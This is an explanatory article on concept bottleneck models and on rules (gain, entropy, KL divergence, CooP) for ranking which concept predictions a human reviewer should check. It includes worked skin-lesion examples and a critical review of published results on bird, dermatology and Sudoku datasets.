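# Flagging salient concepts for review: ranking the intermediate predictions that most affect an output, and how the rankings mislead

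## Models that decide through named concepts, and what a reviewer can check

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. The concepts are named properties of the input that a person can check. Researchers have built CBMs that grade arthritis from knee x-rays, identify birds and screen skin lesions for melanoma. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) also apply the term to newer software in which a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into an action.

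Because the concepts have names, a person can compare each prediction with the input and correct it if it is wrong. But a case may have dozens of concepts, and a reviewer usually has time for only a handful. Flagging salient concepts for review means ranking the predictions by how much they affect the output, so that the reviewer checks the most influential ones.

### From photograph to diagnosis

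*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) explains the design with a classifier for photographs of skin lesions. Its concepts are visible features such as dots, pigmentation and irregular blood vessels. For each concept k, a detector uses the photograph to estimate the probability q_k that the concept is present. A front-end model f then turns the concepts into a probability of melanoma. In the paper's experiments, f is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every concept that is present and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

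Nothing about the photograph reaches the diagnosis except through the concept scores, hence "bottleneck". (The scores can still carry more about the image than the concepts' names suggest, a problem known as leakage.)

Face-recognition and animal-identification systems used this idea around 2009, before it had its current name, until neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a simple method that resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. On knee x-rays, the result was slightly better than the ordinary network, with a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On bird species, the best concept bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of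 the photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck can therefore reduce accuracy, and how much depends on whether the concepts cover what matters for the task.

### Three ways to train the two stages

The training data consist of inputs, concept labels and final labels, and models usually learn from them in one of three ways. In independent training, the detectors learn concepts from images while the front-end model learns diagnoses from the true concept labels, so the front-end model doesn't receive the detectors' predictions until the full model is in use. In sequential training, the detectors are trained first and the front-end model learns from their predictions, including the errors. Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising a weighted sum of the concept error and the diagnosis error, so the detectors can shift a concept slightly away from its labels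 where that helps the diagnosis.

Independent training is the only method that trains the front-end model on true concept values, which are what a reviewer supplies when correcting a prediction. A front-end model trained on predicted values may come to depend on a systematic mistake in them, and correcting that mistake can then make the diagnosis worse. For this reason, Joren and colleagues insist on independent training.

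*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) notes a drawback of the independent front-end model, which learns from true concept values but receives probabilities at test time. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the independent model did slightly worse than the sequential and joint models with no corrections, but did best when all ten concepts were replaced by their true values. One joint model, trained with very little weight on the concepts, got slightly worse when given the true values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same ordering on bird photographs. It also reports that corrections raised the error of the sequential and joint models on a dermatology dataset, whichever rule picked the concepts to correct.

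Koh's sequential and joint bird classifiers also pass raw scores to the front-end model instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes, the wing is red". Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. With an independent front-end model, a reviewer can enter a 0 or a 1.

### Checking a concept, and withholding an answer

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with any other value. A radiologist who enters "no bone spur" to see whether the arthritis grade would drop is intervening, even if she can see the spur. A confirmation is an intervention in which she checks the x-ray and replaces the predicted probability with what she finds, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Despite the name, a confirmation can overturn the prediction. The other concepts keep their probabilities, and the front-end model recomputes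 the output. Joren and colleagues explicitly assume that she gets the concept right.

Both operations act only on the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis. Entering the true value for swelling can still improve the prediction, because the front-end model uses it as a clue.

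Correcting a few concepts can improve predictions considerably. On the knee x-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts per image cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with seven concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5% with at most one correction per case and to 83.8% with at most five. Correcting all seven added nothing. These are simulations that use the dataset's own labels in place of a reviewer, so they give a best case.

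The model can withhold its prediction, or abstain, when its confidence falls below a set level, so a reviewer need not look at every case. In the skin-lesion example, the front-end model gives a 62% probability of melanoma, but the clinic requires 90%, so the model makes no diagnosis. An expert then confirms that the lesion has dots and irregular vessels, which settles the diagnosis. Formally, the model predicts "no melanoma" if its output is below a threshold τ, predicts "melanoma" if it is above 1 − τ, and abstains otherwise. A 90% requirement means τ = 0.1.

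Coverage is the share of cases on which such a model gives a prediction, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 570 of them right has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 95%. Raising the confidence requirement generally increases selective accuracy but lowers coverage. If the output is calibrated, meaning for example that 90% of the cases given 0.9 are positive, selective accuracy cannot fall below 1 − τ. Confirmation can restore coverage without lowering the requirement.

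Checking concepts takes people time, so Skirzyński and colleagues measure work saved as coverage minus the average share of concepts that people have to check per case. They tested this on images of completed Sudoku boards, where the 27 concepts are the rows, columns and blocks, and a board is valid only if all of them are. With blurry images and a target of 99% selective accuracy, their standard concept bottleneck model covered 58.8% of boards without human checks. Up to three checks per deferred board raised coverage to 70.6% and work saved to 66.6%. Checking every concept on the deferred boards raised coverage to 88.5%, but work saved was still 66.6% because the extra checks offset the gain in coverage.

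### How many concepts, and how good their labels are

In Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the standard dataset in this field, each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wing". Koh and colleagues kept the 112 that are present in at least ten species, and most later work does the same. Checking all 112 on each of the 5,794 test photographs would take roughly 650,000 judgements. Nobody checks them all, so the order of checking matters. Shin and colleagues found that a reviewer had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when choosing them in random order, but only 12 when starting with those whose probabilities were closest to 0.5.

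That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ranking. Many of the 112 concepts are alternative answers to the same question, such as what colour the wing is, so a person who names the wing colour settles several concepts at once. Grouped this way, the concepts form 28 questions per bird. Halving the error then takes 11 answers when the questions are in random order and 7 when they are ranked by uncertainty, so ranking still helps, but much less.

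Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 use the CUB dataset. The table gives their figures for CUB and three medical datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Flaws in the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | annotator errors or doubt, missing values, subjective concepts |
| SkinCon | type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | annotator errors or doubt, subjective concepts |
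| Derm7pt | melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | subjective concepts |
| CheXpert | chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | annotator errors or doubt, missing values, subjective concepts |

The number of concepts in a dataset depends on how researchers prepare it. Derm7pt's seven concepts have several possible values each, and Joren and colleagues split them into 17 yes-or-no concepts. The survey also marks CUB as having no well-defined use, because correcting a bird's wing colour has no clear practical consequence, while correcting a concept in the medical datasets does.

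The bird labels are poor in ways that matter directly for review experiments. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and where one worker saw a red belly, another saw a rufous one. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza and colleagues, 2025) describes how lighting, zoom or viewing angle can lead an annotator to record brown wings as red or the reverse. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025), corrupting 10% of the CUB labels used in training reduced accuracy by 16.6%, and the corrupted concept labels caused nearly all of the drop.

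The usual remedy is a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. This reduces noise but makes some labels false. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts but a few have white ones, and after the vote a simulated reviewer enters black for a white-bellied tern. Researchers also commonly mark concepts as absent when the relevant part is hidden from view, which causes a similar problem. Shin and colleagues applied this practice only to photographs on which every concept prediction was already right, so correct checks should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting level. Labels like these may account for part of a ranking rule's score on CUB.

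### Contribution to the output, and value of a check

"The concepts that most affect the output" can mean the concepts that contributed most to the output the model has just given (attribution), or the concepts that could most change that output if somebody checked them (value of review). People easily confuse the two because a concept with a large weight matters to both, but the two differ when the model is already sure of the concept.

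A small example makes this concrete. Take three concepts, pigmentation, dots and irregular vessels, and the front-end model

f(c) = σ(c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

with each c equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The weights come from a synthetic dataset of Joren and colleagues; the medical names and the probabilities below are arbitrary. Suppose the detectors give pigmentation 0.5, dots 0.4 and irregular vessels 0.98. Averaging f over the eight possible combinations of present and absent, each weighted by its probability, gives a 0.86 chance of melanoma. If the clinic requires 95%, the model abstains.

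| Concept | Weight | q_k | Output if found present | Output if found absent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Dots | 2 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Irregular vessels | 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The last column is an attribution score that Shin and colleagues use, which multiplies the concept's probability by the rate at which the output changes with it. Irregular vessels account for nearly all of the total score. This is fair as an explanation of the 0.86 output, which would be 0.36 without them.

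This ranking is poor advice on what to check. In 98 cases out of 100, the reviewer will find the vessels as predicted, the output will rise only from 0.86 to 0.87, and the model will still abstain. Checking the dots has a 40% chance of raising the output to 0.96 and settling the case. Checking the least certain concept, pigmentation, wouldn't settle it, because neither answer raises the output above 0.95.

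A reviewer still has some reason to check the vessels. In the remaining 2 cases out of 100, the check would show that the model relied heavily on something that isn't there, and if the true rate of such errors is higher than 2%, the check is more useful than it seems. A usable score therefore has to combine how much a check could change the output with how likely each result is. Joren and colleagues use the variance of the output over the possible results of the check, which they call gain. In this example, gain ranks the dots first.

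## Conceptual safeguards: abstaining, then flagging the concepts that could settle the case

Gain is part of a larger procedure that Joren and colleagues call a conceptual safeguard, which is added to a trained concept bottleneck model. The safeguard computes an output that accounts for the detectors' uncertainty, withholds the answer when that output is too close to the middle of its range, and gives a reviewer a list of concepts whose confirmation might settle the case.

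For a second photograph, the detectors give pigmentation (c₁) a probability of 0.5, dots (c₂) 0.7 and irregular vessels (c₃) 0.97. The front-end model is still f(c) = σ(c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ − 2). The clinic again requires 95% confidence, so τ = 0.05 and the model abstains whenever its output lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

### Carrying the detectors' uncertainty through to the output

The front-end model was trained on true concept values, so it has no natural way to use a probability of 0.7. The easiest fix is to round to 0 or 1. Dots and vessels become 1, pigmentation could round to either, and the output is 0.953 or 0.982. Both are above 0.95, so the model would diagnose melanoma even though the detector's prediction for dots is quite uncertain.

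Joren and colleagues instead use the weighted average from the first example, which in general is

f(q) = Σ_c f(c) · Π_k q_k^(c_k) · (1 − q_k)^(1 − c_k)

The product is the probability of one combination, with a factor q_k for each concept present and 1 − q_k for each concept absent. The table lists all eight combinations for this lesion.

| Pigmentation | Dots | Irregular vessels | Probability | f(c) |
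|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 0.3395 | 0.982 |
| absent | present | present | 0.3395 | 0.953 |
| present | absent | present | 0.1455 | 0.881 |
| absent | absent | present | 0.1455 | 0.731 |
| present | present | absent | 0.0105 | 0.731 |
| absent | present | absent | 0.0105 | 0.500 |
| present | absent | absent | 0.0045 | 0.269 |
| absent | absent | absent | 0.0045 | 0.119 |

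Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives 0.906, so the model abstains. Joren and colleagues call this step uncertainty propagation.

The formula gives the true probability of melanoma only under two assumptions. First, once the concepts are known, the photograph carries no further information about the diagnosis. Second, the concepts are independent of each other given the photograph, which allows the formula to multiply their probabilities.

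The second assumption often fails. For example, Derm7pt's yes-or-no concepts include mutually exclusive values of the same feature. Suppose a feature has three possible values, exactly one of which must be present, and the detectors give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three were independent, exactly one would be present only 51% of the time, so the formula gives the other 49% of its weight to lesions that cannot exist. In a 2023 version of the paper, Joren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice.

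The sum also has 2^m terms for m concepts. That is 131,072 for the 17 concepts of Derm7pt, which a computer can handle, but about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird concepts. For large models the procedure therefore averages over a random sample of combinations, and the 2023 version used 10,000 draws. The standard error of the output is then at most 0.005, which is small compared with the abstention band but could change the order of concepts that each have only a slight effect.

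The accuracy guarantee depends on calibration, so Joren and colleagues assume that the detectors and the front-end model are each calibrated. They recommend Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities. Where this doesn't work, they suggest treating the output as a score rather than a probability and choosing τ on held-out data.

Propagation also takes one trained model as given, although another model might be just as accurate and rely on different concepts. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train several bottleneck models at once, penalizing them for making similar concept predictions. They treat disagreement between the models as a sign that a case is ambiguous and a reason to abstain. Averaging over one model's concept probabilities cannot reveal this kind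 of uncertainty.

### Where the gain formula comes from

Before a reviewer checks concept k, the result is unknown. With probability q_k she will find the concept, and the output will move to some value a. With probability 1 − q_k she will not, and it will move to some value b. The average of the two, q_k·a + (1 − q_k)·b, is exactly the current output, so a check doesn't push the output in either direction on average. What differs between concepts is how far the two results lie from that average. The first lies (1 − q_k)(a − b) above it and the second q_k(a − b) below it. Squaring both distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives the variance:

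Gain(k) = q_k(1 − q_k) · (a − b)²

The first factor measures uncertainty about the concept. It peaks at 0.25 when q_k is 0.5 and falls to zero when the detector is certain. The second measures how much the output depends on the concept (a − b is also the gradient of the averaged output with respect to q_k).

| Concept | Weight | q_k | Output if found present | Output if found absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
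| Pigmentation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.871 | 0.0012 |
| Dots | 2 | 0.70 | 0.957 | 0.788 | 0.0060 |
| Irregular vessels | 3 | 0.97 | 0.919 | 0.489 | 0.0054 |

The dots have the highest gain, although pigmentation is the most uncertain concept and the vessels have the largest weight. The dots are also the only concept worth checking first, because no other single check can end the abstention. There is a 70% chance that the reviewer finds dots, in which case the output rises to 0.957 and the model diagnoses melanoma.

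If she finds no dots, the output falls to 0.788. Without dots, the front-end model's output must be between 0.119 and 0.881 whatever the other two concepts turn out to be, so checking them can't settle the case and a person will have to make the diagnosis.

The example also shows a weakness of ranking by gain, which measures how far the output could move but ignores where the abstention band ends. Checking the vessels moves the output to 0.919 or 0.489, both inside the band, yet their gain is almost as high as that of the dots. If the detector had given the vessels 0.96 instead of 0.97, they would have ranked first, with a gain of 0.0071 against 0.0062, and checking them would still not have ended the abstention. A rule that ranked concepts by their chance of ending the abstention would give the dots 0.7 and the other two concepts 0.

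### Spending a review budget across many cases

Reviewers usually face a batch of cases, some of which deserve more attention than others. The selection algorithm of Joren and colleagues starts with all the cases on which the model abstained, a cost for checking each concept, and a total budget. It finds the case and concept with the highest gain in the batch and adds that concept to the case's list. Then it subtracts the cost from the budget and looks for the next highest gain, until the budget runs out or every concept is on a list. One case may end up with five flagged concepts and another with none.

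A concept's cost can reflect the time or expertise needed to check it. A volunteer can confirm that a wing is red, while naming the species may take an ornithologist, so checking concepts can take less time or expertise than handing over the whole case. But this algorithm ranks concepts by gain alone and uses costs only to track how much of the budget is left. A concept that takes an hour to check goes ahead of one that takes a minute if its gain is even slightly higher, which is hard to justify when the budget is small. Ranking by gain divided by cost would be an obvious improvement.

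The algorithm calculates every gain from the detectors' original probabilities, so it can prepare the whole list before the review starts, but it doesn't update the list based on what the reviewer finds. With a budget of two checks for the lesion above, it flags the dots and then the vessels. The second check can't help, because the case is already settled if the reviewer finds dots, and nothing can settle it if she doesn't.

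An additional check can make the model abstain again on a case it had already settled. Suppose the reviewer finds dots, which brings the output to 0.957, and then finds no pigmentation. The output drops to 0.939 and the model abstains again. This contradicts Joren and colleagues' claim that confirmation will in principle always improve coverage. The second abstention may well be right, because the reviewer now knows more about the lesion, but anyone who judges a list of checks by coverage alone will count it as a loss.

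### Results on birds and skin lesions

Joren and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. Two use the CUB bird photographs, one for recognising warblers and one for recognising flycatchers. Two use Derm7pt, one for detecting melanoma and one for detecting skin cancer more broadly. The other two, noisyconcepts25 and noisyconcepts75, are synthetic. Each has three concepts and labels that follow the front-end rule of the running example, but the amount of noise in the concepts differs. The tests used each dataset's labels in place of a reviewer.

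They compared targeted checks, chosen by gain, with checks chosen at random, at budgets of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They say the budget controls how many examples the reviewer confirms, so a 20% budget doesn't translate directly into a number of concepts. The table shows coverage at the strictest threshold, τ = 0.05. The last two columns use a 20% budget.

| Dataset | No propagation, no checks | Propagation, no checks | No propagation, random checks | Propagation, targeted checks |
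|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 17.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Flycatcher | 26.9% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma | 0.0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 52.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Noisyconcepts25 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noisyconcepts75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On three of the datasets, the full method covers far more cases than random checks do. But the last column adds both propagation and targeting to the one before it, and Joren and colleagues separate their effects only for flycatchers. There, random checks covered 46.2% of the photographs without propagation and 63.5% with it. Choosing the checks by gain raised coverage to 84.6%, so ranking the concepts added about 21 percentage points.

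All the flycatcher figures in the paper's tables are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the test set had 52 photographs and that the benefit from ranking amounted to 11 photographs. The same reasoning suggests 70 test images for melanoma and 82 for skin cancer. The paper gives no error bars.

Several results are plainly unfavourable. On skin cancer, targeted checks covered nothing at τ = 0.05 with any budget, while random checks without propagation managed 3.7%, 6.1% and 0% as the budget grew. At τ = 0.1, propagation alone covered 36.6% of the skin-cancer cases, and targeted checks with a 20% budget raised this only to 39.0%. On warblers, an ordinary network that goes straight from the photograph to the answer covered 86.0% at τ = 0.05 with no human help at all, not much less than the safeguard's 90.0%. (On melanoma the same kind of network covered nothing at any threshold.)

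Propagation can also reduce coverage on the flycatchers dataset. When nobody checks anything, it cuts coverage from 26.9% to 0% at τ = 0.05 and by 6 to 8 points at the three looser thresholds. These figures come from Joren and colleagues' table, although they write that propagation makes little difference in this case.

How bad this is depends on what the tables measure. According to their captions, the figures are coverage at a threshold. An overconfident model can cover more cases without being more accurate, so a drop in coverage might reflect sensible caution. But the synthetic results don't fit the captions. Under the rule that generates their labels, half of the eight concept combinations have an output between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that abstains in this range could hardly answer every case, yet the reported coverage for noisyconcepts25 at τ = 0.2 with a 50% budget is 100%.

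The numbers make more sense as the largest share of cases the model could answer while keeping its selective accuracy at 1 − τ or above. If so, the 0% for flycatchers is a real failure, because with propagation no cut-off gave answers that were at least 95% accurate. But with 52 photographs, one or two confident mistakes would be enough to cause it.

Coverage doesn't always rise with the budget either. For flycatchers at τ = 0.05, targeted checks covered 100% of the photographs with a 10% budget, 84.6% with 20% and 100% again with 50%. For warblers the figures were 85.3%, 90.0% and 86.7%. Additional checks may have reopened some cases, as in the lesion example, and test sets this small would also produce some of the fluctuation. The size of any single improvement is therefore uncertain, but targeted checks outperformed random ones on warblers, flycatchers and melanoma at all three budgets.

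Average coverage can also hide differences in who benefits. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention may widen gaps in coverage or accuracy between groups of people, and that the cause would be hard to find when it could lie in the concept labels as well as the model.

### Counting the reviewer's work: the Sudoku test

Coverage counts a case as settled whether it took one check or twenty. The work-saved measure of Skirzyński and colleagues also subtracts the work of checking, which in their Sudoku test is 1/27 of a board per concept. Ustun is an author of both papers, so this further test is not an independent replication.

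The dataset has 1,000 completed boards, half of them valid. The handwriting differs on every board, and some cells contain small pencil marks. The researchers used 600 boards for training, 200 for setting the abstention threshold and 200 for testing. They drew each board at 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and at 10, where it is hard to read.

The reviewing procedure avoids two of the problems described above. It divides each concept's score by the cost of checking it, and it selects one concept at a time, recomputing the output after each check and stopping as soon as it leaves the abstention band. The score also uses the absolute change in the output, whereas gain uses the squared change. Squaring favours concepts that could cause a large change but probably won't, so using the absolute change moves pigmentation ahead of the vessels in the running example, while the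 dots stay first.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared the standard concept bottleneck model with three variants. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single number. A probabilistic model (ProbCBM) uses a probability distribution over such vectors. An energy-based model (ECBM) learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. The table shows work saved at a target of 99% selective accuracy.

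| Model | 50 px, no checks | 50 px, up to 3 | 50 px, all | 10 px, no checks | 10 px, up to 3 | 10 px, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

An ordinary neural network saved only 2.6% of the work on the sharp images and 4.3% on the blurry ones. Most of the benefit of the concept-based models therefore comes from splitting the task into concepts, before anyone checks anything. Up to three checks per deferred board help every model, but on the sharp images the standard model gains only about 2 points, and the improvement is statistically significant only for ProbCBM and ECBM. Many of these figures have standard errors of around 10 points, partly because CEM and ECBM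 never reached the accuracy target on some runs, and the researchers counted those runs as zero coverage.

The first checks are the most productive. On the sharp images, one check settles 19% of the boards that the standard model deferred, three settle 35%, and verifying every concept settles 61%. Work saved peaks at three checks per deferred board, and verifying every concept saves the standard model about 5 points less work than checking none. On the blurry images, work saved peaks at eight checks. A team could choose the number of checks fairly easily, because the number that worked best on the validation boards came within about half a point of the best result on the test boards.

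Verifying everything saves so little because many boards stay deferred even when the model has all 27 true values. On the sharp images, this happened to 42% of the boards deferred by the standard model, 49% for ProbCBM and 38% for ECBM, but only 12% for CEM. The problem lies in the front-end model, since a reviewer has replaced all the detectors' predictions.

An invalid board may break only two of the 27 constraints. The standard model's front end adds up a weight for each satisfied constraint, so a board that satisfies 25 scores almost as high as one that satisfies all 27. On average, this front end assigned an 89% probability of being valid to boards with two broken constraints, and 54% to boards with four. The model could therefore keep abstaining even after a reviewer has found two rows with repeated digits and entered both, though she already knows the board is invalid.

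In this task, the designers could simply write the correct rule into the front-end model. Its averaged output would then be the product of all the concept probabilities, P, and the gain formula would reduce to

Gain(k) = P² · (1 − q_k) / q_k

This is largest for the constraint with the lowest probability of being satisfied. The reviewer would start with the row, column or block most likely to be broken, and a single confirmed violation would show that the board is invalid. Skirzyński and colleagues built such a front end to test resistance to wrong training labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, it lost no accuracy, while the learned version lost about five points. In medicine nobody can write down the true rule, so a learned front-end model may keep cases deferred for the same reason, and ranking the concepts differently would not fix that.

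Lowering the image resolution reduced the accuracy of the concept detectors only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If the errors had been independent, the shares would have been about 50% and 89%. The errors cluster because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. Uncertainty propagation leaves out this dependence, so when a reviewer finds one wrong constraint, the probabilities of the others that share its cells don't change, even though the reviewer now has reason to doubt them.

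How much checking helps also depends on how strict the target is. On the blurry images, three checks per deferred board raised the standard model's work saved by 8 points at a 99% target, by 9 at 95% and by 4 at 90%, where the model already saved 94.5% without checks. On the sharp images at 90%, it saved 99.4% without checks, which left almost no room for improvement. With up to three checks, the results changed by less than 3 points when blocks were assumed to take twice as much effort to check as rows and columns.

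The Sudoku results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen checks, so they show how much checking helps but not how much of that benefit comes from the ranking. The direct evidence for gain is still the comparison on birds and skin lesions.

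## Other rules for choosing which concepts to check first

Gain is one of several rules researchers have proposed for ordering the checks. Most of the others also combine the detector's uncertainty about a concept with the concept's effect on the output, but they measure that effect in different ways. One rule leaves the effect out. Small differences between the formulas can reverse the order of the concepts.

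For the second lesion, the detectors give pigmentation a probability of 0.5, dots 0.7 and irregular vessels 0.97. The front-end weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the averaged output p is 0.906. As before, a is the output if the reviewer finds a concept and b is the output if she doesn't. Ranked by gain, the dots come first, the vessels second and pigmentation last.

### Ranking by uncertainty alone

The simplest rule sends the reviewer to the concepts that the detectors are least sure about. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

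H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 1 when q is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the detector becomes certain. For the lesion, it is 1.00 for pigmentation, 0.88 for dots and 0.19 for vessels. For yes-or-no concepts, ranking by entropy gives the same order as ranking by closeness to 0.5, so the rule takes almost no computation and doesn't involve the front-end model.

Ranking concepts by entropy works well on bird photographs. Shin and colleagues used it to halve the error after 12 corrections instead of 43. Twenty corrections per photograph lowered the error by more than 16 percentage points when the concepts were ranked by entropy and by less than 4 when they were chosen at random. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, five corrections raised accuracy on the same dataset from 74.3% to 81.8% with entropy and to 75.6% at random. When 20% of the training labels were wrong,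 five corrections raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2% with entropy and to 56.2% at random.

Ranking by entropy can prioritize concepts that are uncertain but unimportant. It puts pigmentation first, although neither answer about pigmentation would be enough to classify the lesion.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a mathematical argument that entropy nevertheless finds the concepts worth correcting. The argument starts from the expected fall in the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong prediction) when a reviewer corrects concept k. For a linear front-end model, and to a first approximation, this fall is the average of

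|w_k| · |∂ℓ/∂f| · |q_k − c_k|

Here w_k is the concept's weight, ∂ℓ/∂f is the sensitivity of the loss to the output, and c_k is the concept's true value. This sensitivity is the same for every concept in a given case. The paper then assumes that all the weights are about the same size, which leaves only the detector's expected error. If the concept is present with probability q_k, that error is 2q_k(1 − q_k). Like entropy, it peaks at q_k = 0.5, so both rank the concepts in the same order.

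Pigmentation ranks first only when the weights are equal. With the original weights of 1, 2 and 3, the product of weight and expected error is 0.50 for pigmentation, 0.84 for dots and 0.17 for vessels, so dots rank first.

The paper admits that the assumption may not hold in practice and points to a measured correlation between entropy and what it calls susceptibility. In the proof, susceptibility is the fall in loss from correcting a concept, but in the measurement it is the accuracy that a concept's detector loses when the training labels are noisy. The correlation also appears only among the concepts that noise damages most.

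Another result in the same paper may explain why entropy does well on birds anyway. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all among those that label noise damaged most. If noise also makes the detectors' predictions of these concepts less certain, entropy picks out influential concepts by accident. This may not happen on other datasets.

### Expected change and expected certainty

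Two of the rules that Shin and colleagues tested do use the front-end model. The first ranks concepts by the expected change in the output distribution:

q · D(a‖p) + (1 − q) · D(b‖p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it gives more weight to changes in probability near 0 and 1 than gain does. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 scores more than four times as high as a rise from 0.50 to 0.59, which makes sense if the clinic requires 95% confidence. KL divergence also applies directly to outputs with many classes, such as 200 bird species. The lesion's scores are 0.011 bits for pigmentation, 0.046 for dots and 0.026 for vessels.

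The second rule ranks concepts by how much certainty the check should add, measured as the expected fall in the output's entropy:

H(p) − [q · H(a) + (1 − q) · H(b)]

Shin and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, although they describe it as a decrease and rank concepts from highest score to lowest. As printed, it would rank pigmentation first and the dots last. The sign is probably a misprint, since the rule beat every other usable one in one of their synthetic tests.

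With the sign corrected, the lesion's scores are again 0.011, 0.046 and 0.026. They match because the expected KL divergence equals the expected fall in entropy whenever p is the weighted average of a and b. Full uncertainty propagation makes p that average, so the two rules give the same scores.

They differ when the front-end model receives the probabilities directly, as in Shin and colleagues' main experiments. For the lesion, the output is then σ(0.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.97 − 2) = 0.943 instead of 0.906. Using the probabilities this way makes the model overconfident, and a check tends to correct that. If the reviewer finds dots, the output rises slightly to 0.968. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.804. On average, the check raises the entropy of the output from 0.31 to 0.36 bits.

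The entropy-fall rule penalizes this, so all three concepts get negative scores. The dots rank last because checking them would reduce the false confidence most. The KL rule still ranks the dots first because its score rises with movement in either direction.

This may partly explain why the entropy-fall rule performed so inconsistently in the experiments. On the bird data, it did worse than random choice when the front-end model had learned from predicted concepts. On synthetic data, it did worse than random choice when every class had a distinctive set of concepts, but it was the best usable rule when the classes came in groups of ten very similar ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that reducing uncertainty helps most when the model has to separate similar classes.

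Both rules require extra computation because the front-end model must run twice for each concept. For 112 concepts, that is about 226 runs, counting overheads. Shin and colleagues measured 0.03 milliseconds per run, so all the runs together take about 7 milliseconds, while a person takes about 0.7 seconds to label one concept. The extra computation would matter only if the front-end model were very slow.

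### CooP: adding up uncertainty, influence and cost

Cooperative Prediction, or CooP, is the rule proposed in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*. It adds three scores:

α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the class the model currently predicts. Each score is first rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights α, β and γ are chosen by trying different values on held-out data. The policy selects the concept with the highest total, enters the answer, and recomputes the scores.

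The influence term has a serious flaw. As printed, it is the absolute difference between the average output after the check and the output now:

|q · a + (1 − q) · b − p|

With full uncertainty propagation, checking a concept doesn't change the output on average, so every concept has zero influence and CooP ranks concepts only by entropy and cost. If costs are equal, it ranks pigmentation first.

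The influence term is non-zero only if the front-end model is nonlinear and receives the probabilities directly, as it did in the CooP experiments. Under those conditions, influence for the lesion is 0.006 for pigmentation, 0.024 for dots and 0.010 for vessels. If each score is divided by its largest value among the three concepts and the two weights are equal, CooP ranks dots first, pigmentation second and vessels third.

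Even then, the term doesn't measure how far a check could move the output. Suppose a model has one concept, f(c) = σ(4c − 2), and a detector gives the concept a probability of 0.5. The output is 0.5, and a check will move it to 0.88 or 0.12. The changes cancel, so the influence is zero although the check decides the case. The term instead measures the error from feeding in a probability rather than averaging the output over the concept's two possible values. That error is largest for the dots, which is why the ranking happens to be good here. Averaging the absolute changes, instead of taking the absolute value of the average change, would fix the problem.

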